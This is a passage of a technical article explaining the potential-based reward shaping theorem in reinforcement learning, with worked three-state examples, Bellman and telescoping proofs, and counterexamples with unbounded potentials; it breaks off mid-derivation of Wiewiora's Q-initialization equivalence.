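# The potential-based shaping theorem: proofs of sufficiency and necessity

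## The theorem and the small environment used to test it

The potential-based shaping theorem is a result in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It concerns reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards during training to guide the agent towards behaviour that the task itself rewards only rarely or late. These rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. The designer assigns a number to every state, and the bonus for each step is the discounted number of the state the agent reaches minus the number of the state it leaves. Bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is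 best, while any other fixed bonus changes it in at least some environments. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus (1975) with a similar result.

### The circling bicycle

An experiment from the year before the theorem shows what can go wrong with shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the balancing task. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, its first and second derivatives, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to the side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over, and the agent fell about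 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, quotes their account of the outcome: the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On one half of each circle the bicycle drew nearer to the goal and earned reward. On the other half it moved away free of charge. Every lap made a profit, so the agent had no reason to stop. (Some retellings, such as Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, blame a bonus for balancing. In the original experiment the trouble came from the bonus for progress.)

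Klassen illustrates the failure with a row of four states, s₁ to s₄, with the goal just beyond s₄. An agent loses 1 point for each step between the four states and gains 100 for the step into the goal, and delay does not reduce the value of a reward. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every step to the right within the row. A step right now gains the agent 2 points, and a step left still loses it 1. If the agent keeps moving back and forth between two neighbouring states, it gains 1 point every two steps and eventually has more than it could have gained by reaching the goal.

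The fix is to make the bonus negative for a step back. We assign the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 to s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, assign 9 to the goal as well, and set the bonus to the new state's number minus the old state's. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Moving back and forth therefore loses 2 points every two steps, as it did before the bonus was added. The theorem generalizes this fix, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, identifies the bicycle's failure as its motive.

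### Definitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice, written M = (S, A, T, γ, R), where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The transition dynamics T give the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s, regardless of what happened earlier. The reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) for each transition. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. Below, γ is less than 1 unless stated otherwise.

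A policy π is a rule that picks an action π(s) in every state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ the reward on the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Transitions can be random, so what counts in comparing policies is the expected return. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return from s onwards:

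V^π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, follow π]

The Q-value concerns a single decision. It is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, whatever π would have picked there, and follows π from the next state on:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

Q*(s, a) is the highest Q-value that any policy can achieve for that state and action. A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q*:

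π*(s) ∈ argmax_a Q*(s, a)

The symbol ∈ allows for ties. If two actions share the highest Q* in some state, an optimal policy may pick either, so the MDP has several optimal policies. The theorem therefore concerns sets of optimal policies. Membership in such a set depends only on how Q* ranks the actions within each state, not on the size of the Q-values or on comparisons between states.

Q* also satisfies an equation that makes no mention of policies, the Bellman optimality equation:

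Q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]

In words, the best that can follow from an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. When γ is below 1, exactly one function satisfies this equation. Suppose two functions did, and let d be the largest gap between them over all states and actions. The rewards on the right-hand side are the same for both functions, and the remaining terms are multiplied by γ, so the right-hand sides differ by at most γd. The left-hand sides differ by d for some state and action. Hence d ≤ γd, and since γ is below 1, d must be 0. Any function that satisfies the equation is therefore Q*, and the proof of sufficiency relies on this.

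### The statement of the theorem

A shaping term F is a fixed function that assigns a number F(s, a, s′) to each transition. The original environment has the task reward R. The shaped environment has the reward R + F and the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. The agent learns in the shaped environment, but the designer still judges it by R alone.

F is potential-based if there is a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number such that

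F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for all s, a and s′. The action does not appear on the right, so a potential-based term pays the same for every action that leads from s to s′. Klassen's first bonus fails the definition for a different reason. Without discounting it would need Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) = 3 for the step forward and Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₂) = 0 for the step back, and no two numbers satisfy both.

The theorem has two halves. Let the states, the actions, γ and F come first.

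- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, then for all transition dynamics T and every task reward R, the original and the shaped environment have the same optimal policies.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, then there are transition dynamics T and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal in the shaped environment is optimal in the original one.

Ng and colleagues also cover γ = 1, for tasks that are certain to end, with some extra care over the final state.

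Much of the theorem's strength comes from the words "for all" and "there are". A designer can add a potential-based term without knowing the dynamics, which are often unknown in reinforcement learning. The optimal policies stay the same even if the potential is a poor guess about which states are good. However, as Parr points out, a terrible potential can slow learning and send the agent exploring in useless directions. The 1999 theorem addresses only whether a solution of the shaped environment also solves the original one. Bahrpeyma separates this question from whether the shaped environment is easier to solve, and finds far less theory on the second.

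The necessity half of the theorem describes a worse failure than a difference between two sets of optimal policies. If two actions tie in the original environment and F adds a small reward to one of them, the shaped environment has fewer optimal policies, but each of them is still optimal in the original. In the theorem's failure, every policy that is optimal in the shaped environment is suboptimal in the original one, so an agent that has learned perfectly from the shaped rewards still does the task less well than it could.

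That failure need not occur in the designer's own environment. The necessity proof gives one pair of T and R for each unsafe F, and a wider range of changes can be harmless for a single known task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises that range for each task.

### Why multiplying the rewards is no counterexample

There is a familiar change to rewards that never alters the optimal policies and yet does not look potential-based. Multiply every reward by the same positive number c. Every return grows by the factor c, every Q-value does too, and the ranking of actions stays as it was. Now write the new reward as an addition:

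cR = R + (c − 1)R

The added term is F = (c − 1)R, which in general does not equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ. At first, this seems to be a harmless term that the necessity result rules out.

The answer is that the theorem fixes F before R, so the same F must work for every R. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) restates the theorem in this order, listing F among the givens and introducing the reward function afterwards. By contrast, multiplying the reward by c adds (c − 1)R, so F changes when R does.

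A single decision with two actions shows the difference. Suppose "left" and "right" both lead from one state to the same absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no further reward. The task reward is 2 for left and 1 for right. Doubling it is the same as adding an F that equals 2 for left and 1 for right. Left is the better action both before the change (2 versus 1) and after it (4 versus 2).

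If F stays the same but the task reward becomes 0 for left and 0.5 for right, right is the better action. Adding F gives 2 for left and 1.5 for right, so the only optimal policy in the shaped environment chooses left, the wrong action. Doubling the new reward would have been harmless, but it would have required a different shaping term, one that adds 0 for left and 0.5 for right. The fixed F causes the failure that the necessity result predicts. It cannot be potential-based, because it adds different amounts for two actions with the same starting state and the same next state.

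In their abstract, Ng and colleagues present potential-based shaping as a change one can make in addition to the positive linear transformation, which they describe as familiar from utility theory. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* instead treat scaling as a special case of the theorem, but the example with left and right shows that this is a mistake. Bahrpeyma avoids the mistake by stating necessity for reward transformations in general, with an exception for positive scaling. No such exception is needed when the shaping term stays fixed while R varies. A designer can safely multiply R by a positive number and then add a potential-based term, since neither operation changes the ranking of actions.

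### The three-state environment

Both proofs are easiest to follow with numbers, most of which can come from a very small environment. It has three states, "start", "middle" and "end". The agent's only real choice is at start, where it can take the action "direct", which leads straight to end, or "detour", which leads to middle and then to end. Nothing is random, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state |
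|---|---|---|
| start | direct | end |
| start | detour | middle |
| middle | the only move | end |
| end | the only move | end |

End is an absorbing state. Since γ is below 1, the model has no last step, so the agent keeps moving from end to end after it arrives. A reward function can assign a reward to that move as to any other. If each such move has reward r, the value of being in end is V(end) = r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r.

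There are two policies, one for each action in start, and two Q-values decide between them:

Q*(start, direct) = R(start, direct, end) + 0.9 · V(end)

Q*(start, detour) = R(start, detour, middle) + 0.9 · R(middle, end) + 0.81 · V(end)

The second line applies the Bellman optimality equation twice, once in start and once in middle. The reward for the move out of middle is multiplied by 0.9 because it comes a step later, and V(end) is multiplied by 0.81 because the detour reaches end a step later than the direct route. The same two lines hold in the shaped environment with R + F in place of R, including on the repeated move in end.

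The layout doesn't fix the rewards, so each case below sets its own R and F. The only loop is the repeated move in end, so the agent cannot circle endlessly as the bicycle did. A shaping term can still do harm by changing which of the two routes the agent chooses, and because that is the only choice, the arithmetic is short.

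## A potential added to the three-state environment: the Bellman proof of sufficiency

Suppose that in the three-state environment the direct step from start to end has a task reward of 5. On the detour, the step from start to middle has a task reward of 0 and the step from middle to end has a task reward of 6. The repeated move in end pays nothing, so V(end) = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two Q-values in start are

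Q*(start, direct) = 5

Q*(start, detour) = 0 + 0.9 · 6 = 5.4

The detour is better by 0.4. A designer now adds a potential-based shaping term with Φ(start) = 2, Φ(middle) = 10 and Φ(end) = 0.

| Transition | Task reward R | F = 0.9 · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to end | 5 | 0.9 · 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| start to middle | 0 | 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| middle to end | 6 | 0.9 · 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |
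| end to end | 0 | 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The Q-values in the shaped environment are

Q*shaped(start, direct) = 3

Q*shaped(start, detour) = 7 + 0.9 · (−4) = 3.4

Both have fallen by 2, the potential of start, and the detour is still better by 0.4. The only Q-value in middle has fallen from 6 to −4, a drop of 10, which is the potential of middle.

The bonus of 7 for the step to middle gives that route no net advantage over the direct route. The bonus consists of 9 for reaching middle and −2 for leaving start. Leaving middle then carries a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 at start because it comes one step later. This cancels the 9 for reaching middle and leaves only the −2, which also applies to the direct route.

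The potential of middle therefore has no effect on the choice in start, even if the designer gets it badly wrong. With Φ(middle) = −10, the shaped reward is −11 for the step to middle and 16 for the step from middle to end. The Q-value of the detour is still −11 + 0.9 · 16 = 3.4.

Random transitions don't change the result either. Suppose the detour action reaches middle half of the time and otherwise lands in end with a task reward of 0. Its original Q-value is 0.5 · 5.4 + 0.5 · 0 = 2.7. With the potentials from the table, the shaped return is 3.4 if the action reaches middle and −2 if it lands in end. The average is 0.7, which is again 2 lower than the original Q-value.

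### The derivation

The general proof shows that this happens for all transition dynamics and every task reward. It starts from the Bellman optimality equation of the original environment:

Q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The right-hand side is an average over next states, and the probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting Φ(s) from the average is the same as subtracting it from every term:

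Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) − γΦ(s′)]

The last two terms share the factor γ. Take it out and move Φ(s′) inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

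This move is legitimate because Φ(s′) is the same number for every next action a′. Taking the same amount off every candidate lowers the maximum by that amount. In start, for example, the larger of 5 and 5.4, minus 2, is 3.4, and so is the larger of 3 and 3.4. With a potential of 2 for direct and 3 for detour, the candidates would become 3 and 2.4 and direct would win. (With such potentials, according to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent must add the potential back to each Q-value before it picks an action.)

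The expression γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaping term F(s, a, s′). If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped environment, with Q̂ in the place of the Q-values.

For the detour in the example, the same steps read

5.4 − 2 = (0 − 2) + 0.9 · 6 = (0 + 9 − 2) + 0.9 · (6 − 10) = 7 − 3.6 = 3.4

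The 9 is γΦ(middle). The shaping reward adds it, and the lower value of middle subtracts it. The two terms cancel only if F uses the same discount factor as the environment.

### Why matching the equation is enough

The derivation shows that Q̂ satisfies the shaped environment's Bellman equation, but not yet that Q̂ gives the optimal Q-values there. Those values, Q*shaped, also satisfy the equation, so the two functions must be equal if the equation has only one solution.

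Teaching versions of the proof tend to pass over this point. Klassen goes straight from the matching equation to the conclusion. The solutions to a 2022 problem set from *CS234*, a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, do the same, with the remark that the equation holds only for the optimal Q-values. Parr works in the opposite direction, adding Φ(s) to both sides of the shaped environment's Bellman equation to show that Q*shaped + Φ satisfies the original equation. He then notes in his slides that the equation holds when Q*shaped = Q* − Φ. The proof requires that it hold only when Q*shaped = Q* − Φ, which follows from the uniqueness of the solution.

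The argument for uniqueness in the definitions above relied on one claim without proof: if two functions differ by at most d, the right-hand sides of the Bellman equation differ by at most γd. The claim is easiest to state with the Bellman operator 𝒯. The operator takes any table Q of numbers, one for each state and action, and returns a new table:

(𝒯Q)(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

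A solution of the Bellman equation is a table that the operator leaves unchanged. The claim is that the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables multiplies the largest difference between their corresponding entries by at most γ, a fixed factor below 1.

The only difficulty is the maximum, since the two tables may have different best actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* deals with it as follows. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two tables whose entries differ by at most d. Take a next state s′, suppose that Q₁ has the larger maximum there, and let b be the action that attains it. The maximum of Q₂ is at least Q₂(s′, b), so

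max_a′ Q₁(s′, a′) − max_a′ Q₂(s′, a′) ≤ Q₁(s′, b) − Q₂(s′, b) ≤ d

If Q₂ has the larger maximum, the same argument works with the tables swapped. The maxima therefore differ by at most d in every next state, and so do their averages over next states. The operator multiplies these averages by γ and adds the same rewards for both tables, so the new tables differ by at most γd.

That was the missing claim, so the Bellman equation has only one solution. The rewards dropped out of the argument, so it holds for R + F as well as for R, and it follows that

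Q*shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action.

The contraction also gives a way to compute the solution, called value iteration, which starts with any table and applies the operator repeatedly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that after k rounds the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. *CertRL* (2020), a library for the proof checker Coq, contains a proof that value iteration converges.

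In the three-state environment, value iteration from a table of zeros needs two rounds.

| Round | Original: direct | Original: detour | Shaped: direct | Shaped: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 3 | 3.4 |

After one round, direct has the higher value in the original table, because the reward of 6 has not yet reached start, while the detour already has the higher value in the shaped table. After two rounds, the same action is best in both tables, and their values differ by exactly 2. So a potential can change the intermediate results a great deal, but it cannot change which action is best at the end.

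### Two cases in which the equation has more solutions

Uniqueness requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, the equation for the absorbing state in the example is Q(end) = 0 + Q(end), which every number satisfies. Suppose the designer sets Φ(end) = 4. The derivation still gives Q̂(end) = −4, which solves the shaped equation, but the true shaped value is 0 because the repeated move in end has a shaping reward of 4 − 4 = 0. The error carries over to start, where Q̂ for the direct route is 5 − 2 = 3 but the true shaped value is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. This is why Klassen requires the absorbing state's potential to be 0 when γ = 1.

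The argument also needs the largest gap d to be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many states, the potential could grow without limit, and then even sufficiency can fail, so Bahrpeyma adds the condition that Φ is bounded.

Let the discount factor be 0.5, and suppose the agent can leave start in two ways. One leads to end with a task reward of 0.2. The other leads into an endless row of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the agent can only move forward and every task reward is 0. Let state n of the row have potential 2ⁿ, and let start and end have potential 0. The shaping reward is then 0.5 · 1 − 0 = 0.5 for the step from start into the row, and 0.5 · 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2ⁿ = 0 for each step along it, so later shaping rewards never offset the initial 0.5. In the shaped environment, entering the row has a return of 0.5 and going to end has a return of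 0.2, so the best action has changed, although F has exactly the form that the theorem requires.

### From Q-values to optimal policies

Within a state, Φ(s) is a constant, so

argmax_a Q*shaped(s, a) = argmax_a [Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)] = argmax_a Q*(s, a)

The two environments therefore have the same best actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise describes the change in the Q-values as a potential that does not depend on the action. Actions that tied before still tie, and the gap between a good action and a bad one stays the same, as the gap of 0.4 does in the example.

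Shaping does change how the states compare. In the original environment, middle has a higher optimal value than start (6 against 5.4), but in the shaped environment it has a lower one (−4 against 3.4). Anyone who uses the learned values to judge which states are good will be misled unless they add the potential back. This change doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because in start it compares the available actions rather than comparing start with middle, and the Q-value of the detour already includes the bonus of 7 for the step.

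Wang and colleagues restate the sufficiency half in one direction only: every policy that is optimal in the shaped environment is optimal in the original one. For the reverse direction, treat the shaped environment as the starting point and add a second shaping term with the potential −Φ:

γ(−Φ(s′)) − (−Φ(s)) = −F(s, a, s′)

This term is potential-based too, and it cancels F, so the result is the original environment. In the example it adds 2, −7 and 10 to the shaped rewards 3, 7 and −4, which restores the task rewards 5, 0 and 6. The one-way statement now says that every policy that is optimal in the original environment is optimal in the shaped one. (The drop by Φ(s) holds for the Q-values of every policy, not only for the optimal ones.)

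### The potential Φ = V*

Write V*(s) for the optimal value of a state, the highest Q*(s, a) among its actions. Since every Q-value in s falls by Φ(s), the highest one does too:

V*shaped(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues (1999) note that choosing Φ = V* makes every optimal state value in the shaped environment zero. In the example, this gives Φ(start) = 5.4, Φ(middle) = 6 and Φ(end) = 0.

| Transition | Task reward R | F | Shaped reward R + F |
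|---|---|---|---|
| start to end | 5 | 0 − 5.4 = −5.4 | −0.4 |
| start to middle | 0 | 0.9 · 6 − 5.4 = 0 | 0 |
| middle to end | 6 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 |
| end to end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour now earns 0 at every step, and the direct route immediately loses 0.4, which is how much worse it was than the detour in the original environment.

The same holds in general. The expected shaped reward for action a in state s is

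Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the action, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) accordingly treats shaping with V* as equivalent to using the optimal advantage as the reward. With such rewards the agent no longer needs to plan, because it acts optimally by always taking the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

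Ng and colleagues remarked that with Φ = V* only the non-zero Q-values would remain to be learned. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that an agent cannot know in advance which Q-values are zero, and that the main benefit is in credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. In the original environment, the wrong action in start gives a reward of 5 immediately, while the right one gives nothing until a step later. With Φ = V*, the wrong action gives a reward of −0.4 immediately, and no later reward can make up for it.

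Zou and colleagues call this potential optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency. Their proof establishes the sign of the expected rewards but does not bound how fast any algorithm learns. The sign is guaranteed only on average. Suppose a state has a single action, with a task reward of 0, that leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original state is worth 4.5. The shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 4.5 in the first case and 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 in the second, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on averaging over batches of experience to reduce it.

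A more basic difficulty is that the designer rarely knows V*. Computing it means solving most of the task, which leaves little for shaping to speed up, so in practice the potential can only be an estimate of V*.

Klassen gives two such estimates from the experiments in the 1999 paper. In a square grid, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so an agent that heads for the goal should advance roughly 0.8 squares per step. The potential is therefore minus the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8. A state eight squares away has a potential of −10. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential is then −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the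 goal directly, n is the number of stages completed, and the 0.5 counts the current stage as half finished. If t = 40 and the agent has collected two flags, the potential is −20.

Zou and colleagues instead learn the estimate from related tasks, such as many different mazes. They train a network so that a few updates on any task bring its state values close to that task's V*, and they use those values as the potential for a new task. The tasks need to have the same states but can have different actions, since a potential depends only on states. In their experiments, the learned potentials made learning much more efficient.

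In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the agent writes proofs for the proof checker Lean and receives its reward at the end of the proof. A potential based on the true values would give a positive signal along the correct part of a proof, a negative one at the first error and nothing afterwards. The paper uses this pattern only as a model for a good step-by-step reward. It does not claim the theorem's guarantee, because the true values are not available. It also allows any increasing function of the values as the potential. By the theorem, every such function leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but in general only the values themselves make the shaped optimal values zero.

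The contraction gives a rough measure of how many rounds of value iteration a good estimate of V* can save. It holds for state values as well as Q-values. The optimal state values in the shaped environment are V* − Φ, so if value iteration starts from zero, its largest initial error is the largest gap between V* and Φ. By the bound of Chen and colleagues, it needs at most about ln(initial error / target error) / (1 − γ) rounds to reach the target error. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a target error of 0.01, that is about 92 rounds if the potential is off by up to 100, and about 46 if it is off by up to 1. If Φ = V*, the state values are correct from the start, and a single round fills in the Q-values. Parr describes this case as convergence in one iteration.

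## Policies that are not optimal and agents still learning: the telescoping proof

The Bellman proof compares the best actions in the original and shaped environments. But an agent in training spends most of its time on policies far from optimal, and training often stops before it reaches an optimal one. A second proof of sufficiency also covers these policies by adding up the shaping rewards along a single trajectory.

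### The sum along one trajectory

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its three shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

When we multiply this out, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The agent receives the potential of each state when it arrives there and pays it back, at the same discount, when it leaves. After T steps the sum is therefore

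F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … + γ^(T−1)F_T = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where F₁ is the shaping reward on the first step, F₂ the one on the second, and so on. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum.

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded (its values never exceed some fixed size), the leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows. The discounted shaping rewards over an endless trajectory then add up to −Φ(s₀), whichever route the agent takes. If an episode ends after finitely many steps, the leftover term can remain. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2, 10 and 0 for start, middle and end, the detour through the middle collects 7 + 0.9 · (−10) = −2, and the direct route also collects −2.

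Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, trace the word "potential" to physics. In a conservative force field, the energy needed to move along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends.

### Every policy loses the same amount

The sum holds for each trajectory separately, before any averaging over random transitions. The expected return from a state s therefore also falls by Φ(s), whatever the dynamics and whatever the policy π:

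V^π_shaped(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q^π_shaped(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

The second line follows because a trajectory that begins with action a in state s also starts in s. A policy has no influence over the state it starts from, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value there, and the policy with the highest value still has the highest value. This proves sufficiency again, without using the Bellman equation or the uniqueness of its solution.

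If an agent in the three-state environment chooses between direct and detour by tossing a fair coin, its value in start is the average of the two Q-values there.

| Quantity in start | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of direct | 5 | 3 |
| Q-value of detour | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Value of the coin policy | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Advantage of direct over the coin policy | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Advantage of detour over the coin policy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
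| Loss of the coin policy against the optimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the policy in that state. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both, so the advantage does not change. Many learning algorithms use estimated advantages to decide which actions to make more likely. If those estimates were exact, they would be the same in both environments.

The last row shows why, as Klassen notes, potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. If training in the shaped environment ends with a policy 0.2 below the optimum, that policy is also 0.2 below the optimum in the original environment. This applies only to the absolute loss. As a share of the optimum, the loss is 3.7% in the original environment and 5.9% in the shaped one. With Φ = V*, the shaped optimum is 0, so the percentage is undefined.

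*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states that if the start state is random, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the start states. Suppose half of the episodes begin in start and half in middle, so that the average potential is 6. The coin policy's expected return falls from 5.6 to −0.4, and that of the policy that always takes the detour falls from 5.7 to −0.3, so their order is unchanged.

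The telescoping argument also covers agents that cannot see the whole state, because the sum does not depend on how the agent chose its actions. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses the argument for agents that see only a small area around themselves. The Bellman proof, by contrast, concerns policies that select actions based on the state.

The converse also holds, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it for returns. Suppose that, for each state s, a shaping term adds the same total W(s) to every infinite trajectory from s. Splitting off the first step gives W(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γW(s′). If we set Φ = −W, this becomes F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the term is potential-based. The necessity half of the theorem needs a further argument, because a term that shifts returns unequally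 could still leave the same policy optimal.

Preserving the order of all policies is a stricter condition than preserving only the optimal ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that, for a single environment with known dynamics, two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes in how a reward is spread over the possible next states while its average stays the same. For example, an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability could give a reward of 4 in one and 0 in the other, instead of 2 in both.

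### Potentials without a bound

The telescoping sum also explains why sufficiency failed earlier in the endless row. The potential there doubled with each step while the discount factor halved its weight, so the leftover term stayed at 0.5.

Jenner and colleagues give an environment in which an ordinary-looking bonus can produce an unbounded potential. The states are the integers, and every step takes the agent one further from 0, so it can choose its direction only at 0. Let F be 1 for every step on the positive side, including the step from 0 to 1, and 0 for every step on the negative side.

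This bonus is potential-based. Set Φ to 0 at 0 and on the whole negative side. On the positive side, the definition requires γΦ(n + 1) − Φ(n) = 1, so each potential follows from the previous one:

Φ(n + 1) = (1 + Φ(n)) / γ

With γ = 0.9, the potentials of 1, 2 and 3 are about 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72, and they keep growing. The leftover term after T steps to the right is

γ^TΦ(T) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

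which tends to 1/(1 − γ), or 10, instead of 0. Now let the task pay 1 for the step from 0 to −1 and nothing else. In the original environment, going left has a return of 1 and going right has a return of 0. In the shaped environment, going left still has a return of 1, but going right has a return of 10, so the optimal policy has changed.

No bounded potential produces this bonus, whatever the value of Φ(0). The potentials on the positive side stay bounded only if Φ(0) = −10, in which case they all equal −10, while those on the negative side stay bounded only if Φ(0) = 0. Jenner and colleagues point out that every reward function on this line comes from some potential, so here the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alone guarantees nothing.

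With infinitely many states, the proof requires only that γ^TΦ(s_T) tend to 0 as T grows. A bounded potential meets this condition, but so does one that changes by at most a fixed amount per step, because it grows at most linearly in T while γ^T shrinks exponentially. The negative distance to a goal therefore works as a potential even on an infinite grid.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) get a bounded potential from a large language model. The model rates an agent's progress towards its current subgoal from 0 to 1, so even wrong ratings stay within that range. In a numerical check with three states, the optimal policy stayed the same under four potentials, one of which had values 10 to 20 times as large as the task rewards.

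However, their bonus does not telescope when the subgoal changes. It uses the old subgoal's ratings for both the old and the new state, but the next step subtracts the new state's rating for the new subgoal. Suppose a state has a rating of 0.9 for the finished subgoal and 0.1 for the next one. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 0.81 on arrival, and the next step subtracts only 0.09 after discounting, which leaves a net gain of 0.72. The terms would cancel if the bonus used the new subgoal's rating for the new state. The check with three states involved no change of subgoal, so it could not reveal the problem.

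### A learner that starts from the potential

The results so far compare the values of fixed policies. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does to an agent while it learns. He considered Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. If it took action a in state s, received the reward r and landed in s′, it computes the error

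δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Of two such learners, the shaped one receives the reward r + F and starts from some table Q₀, while the unshaped one receives only r but starts from the table Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved by induction that if both go through the same experiences, they make identical corrections.

At the start, every entry of the unshaped learner's table exceeds the corresponding entry of the shaped one by Φ(s). Suppose this is still true after some number of steps, and write Q for the shaped learner's table. The unshaped learner's next error is

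r + γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

As in the Bellman proof, Φ(s′) can leave the maximum:

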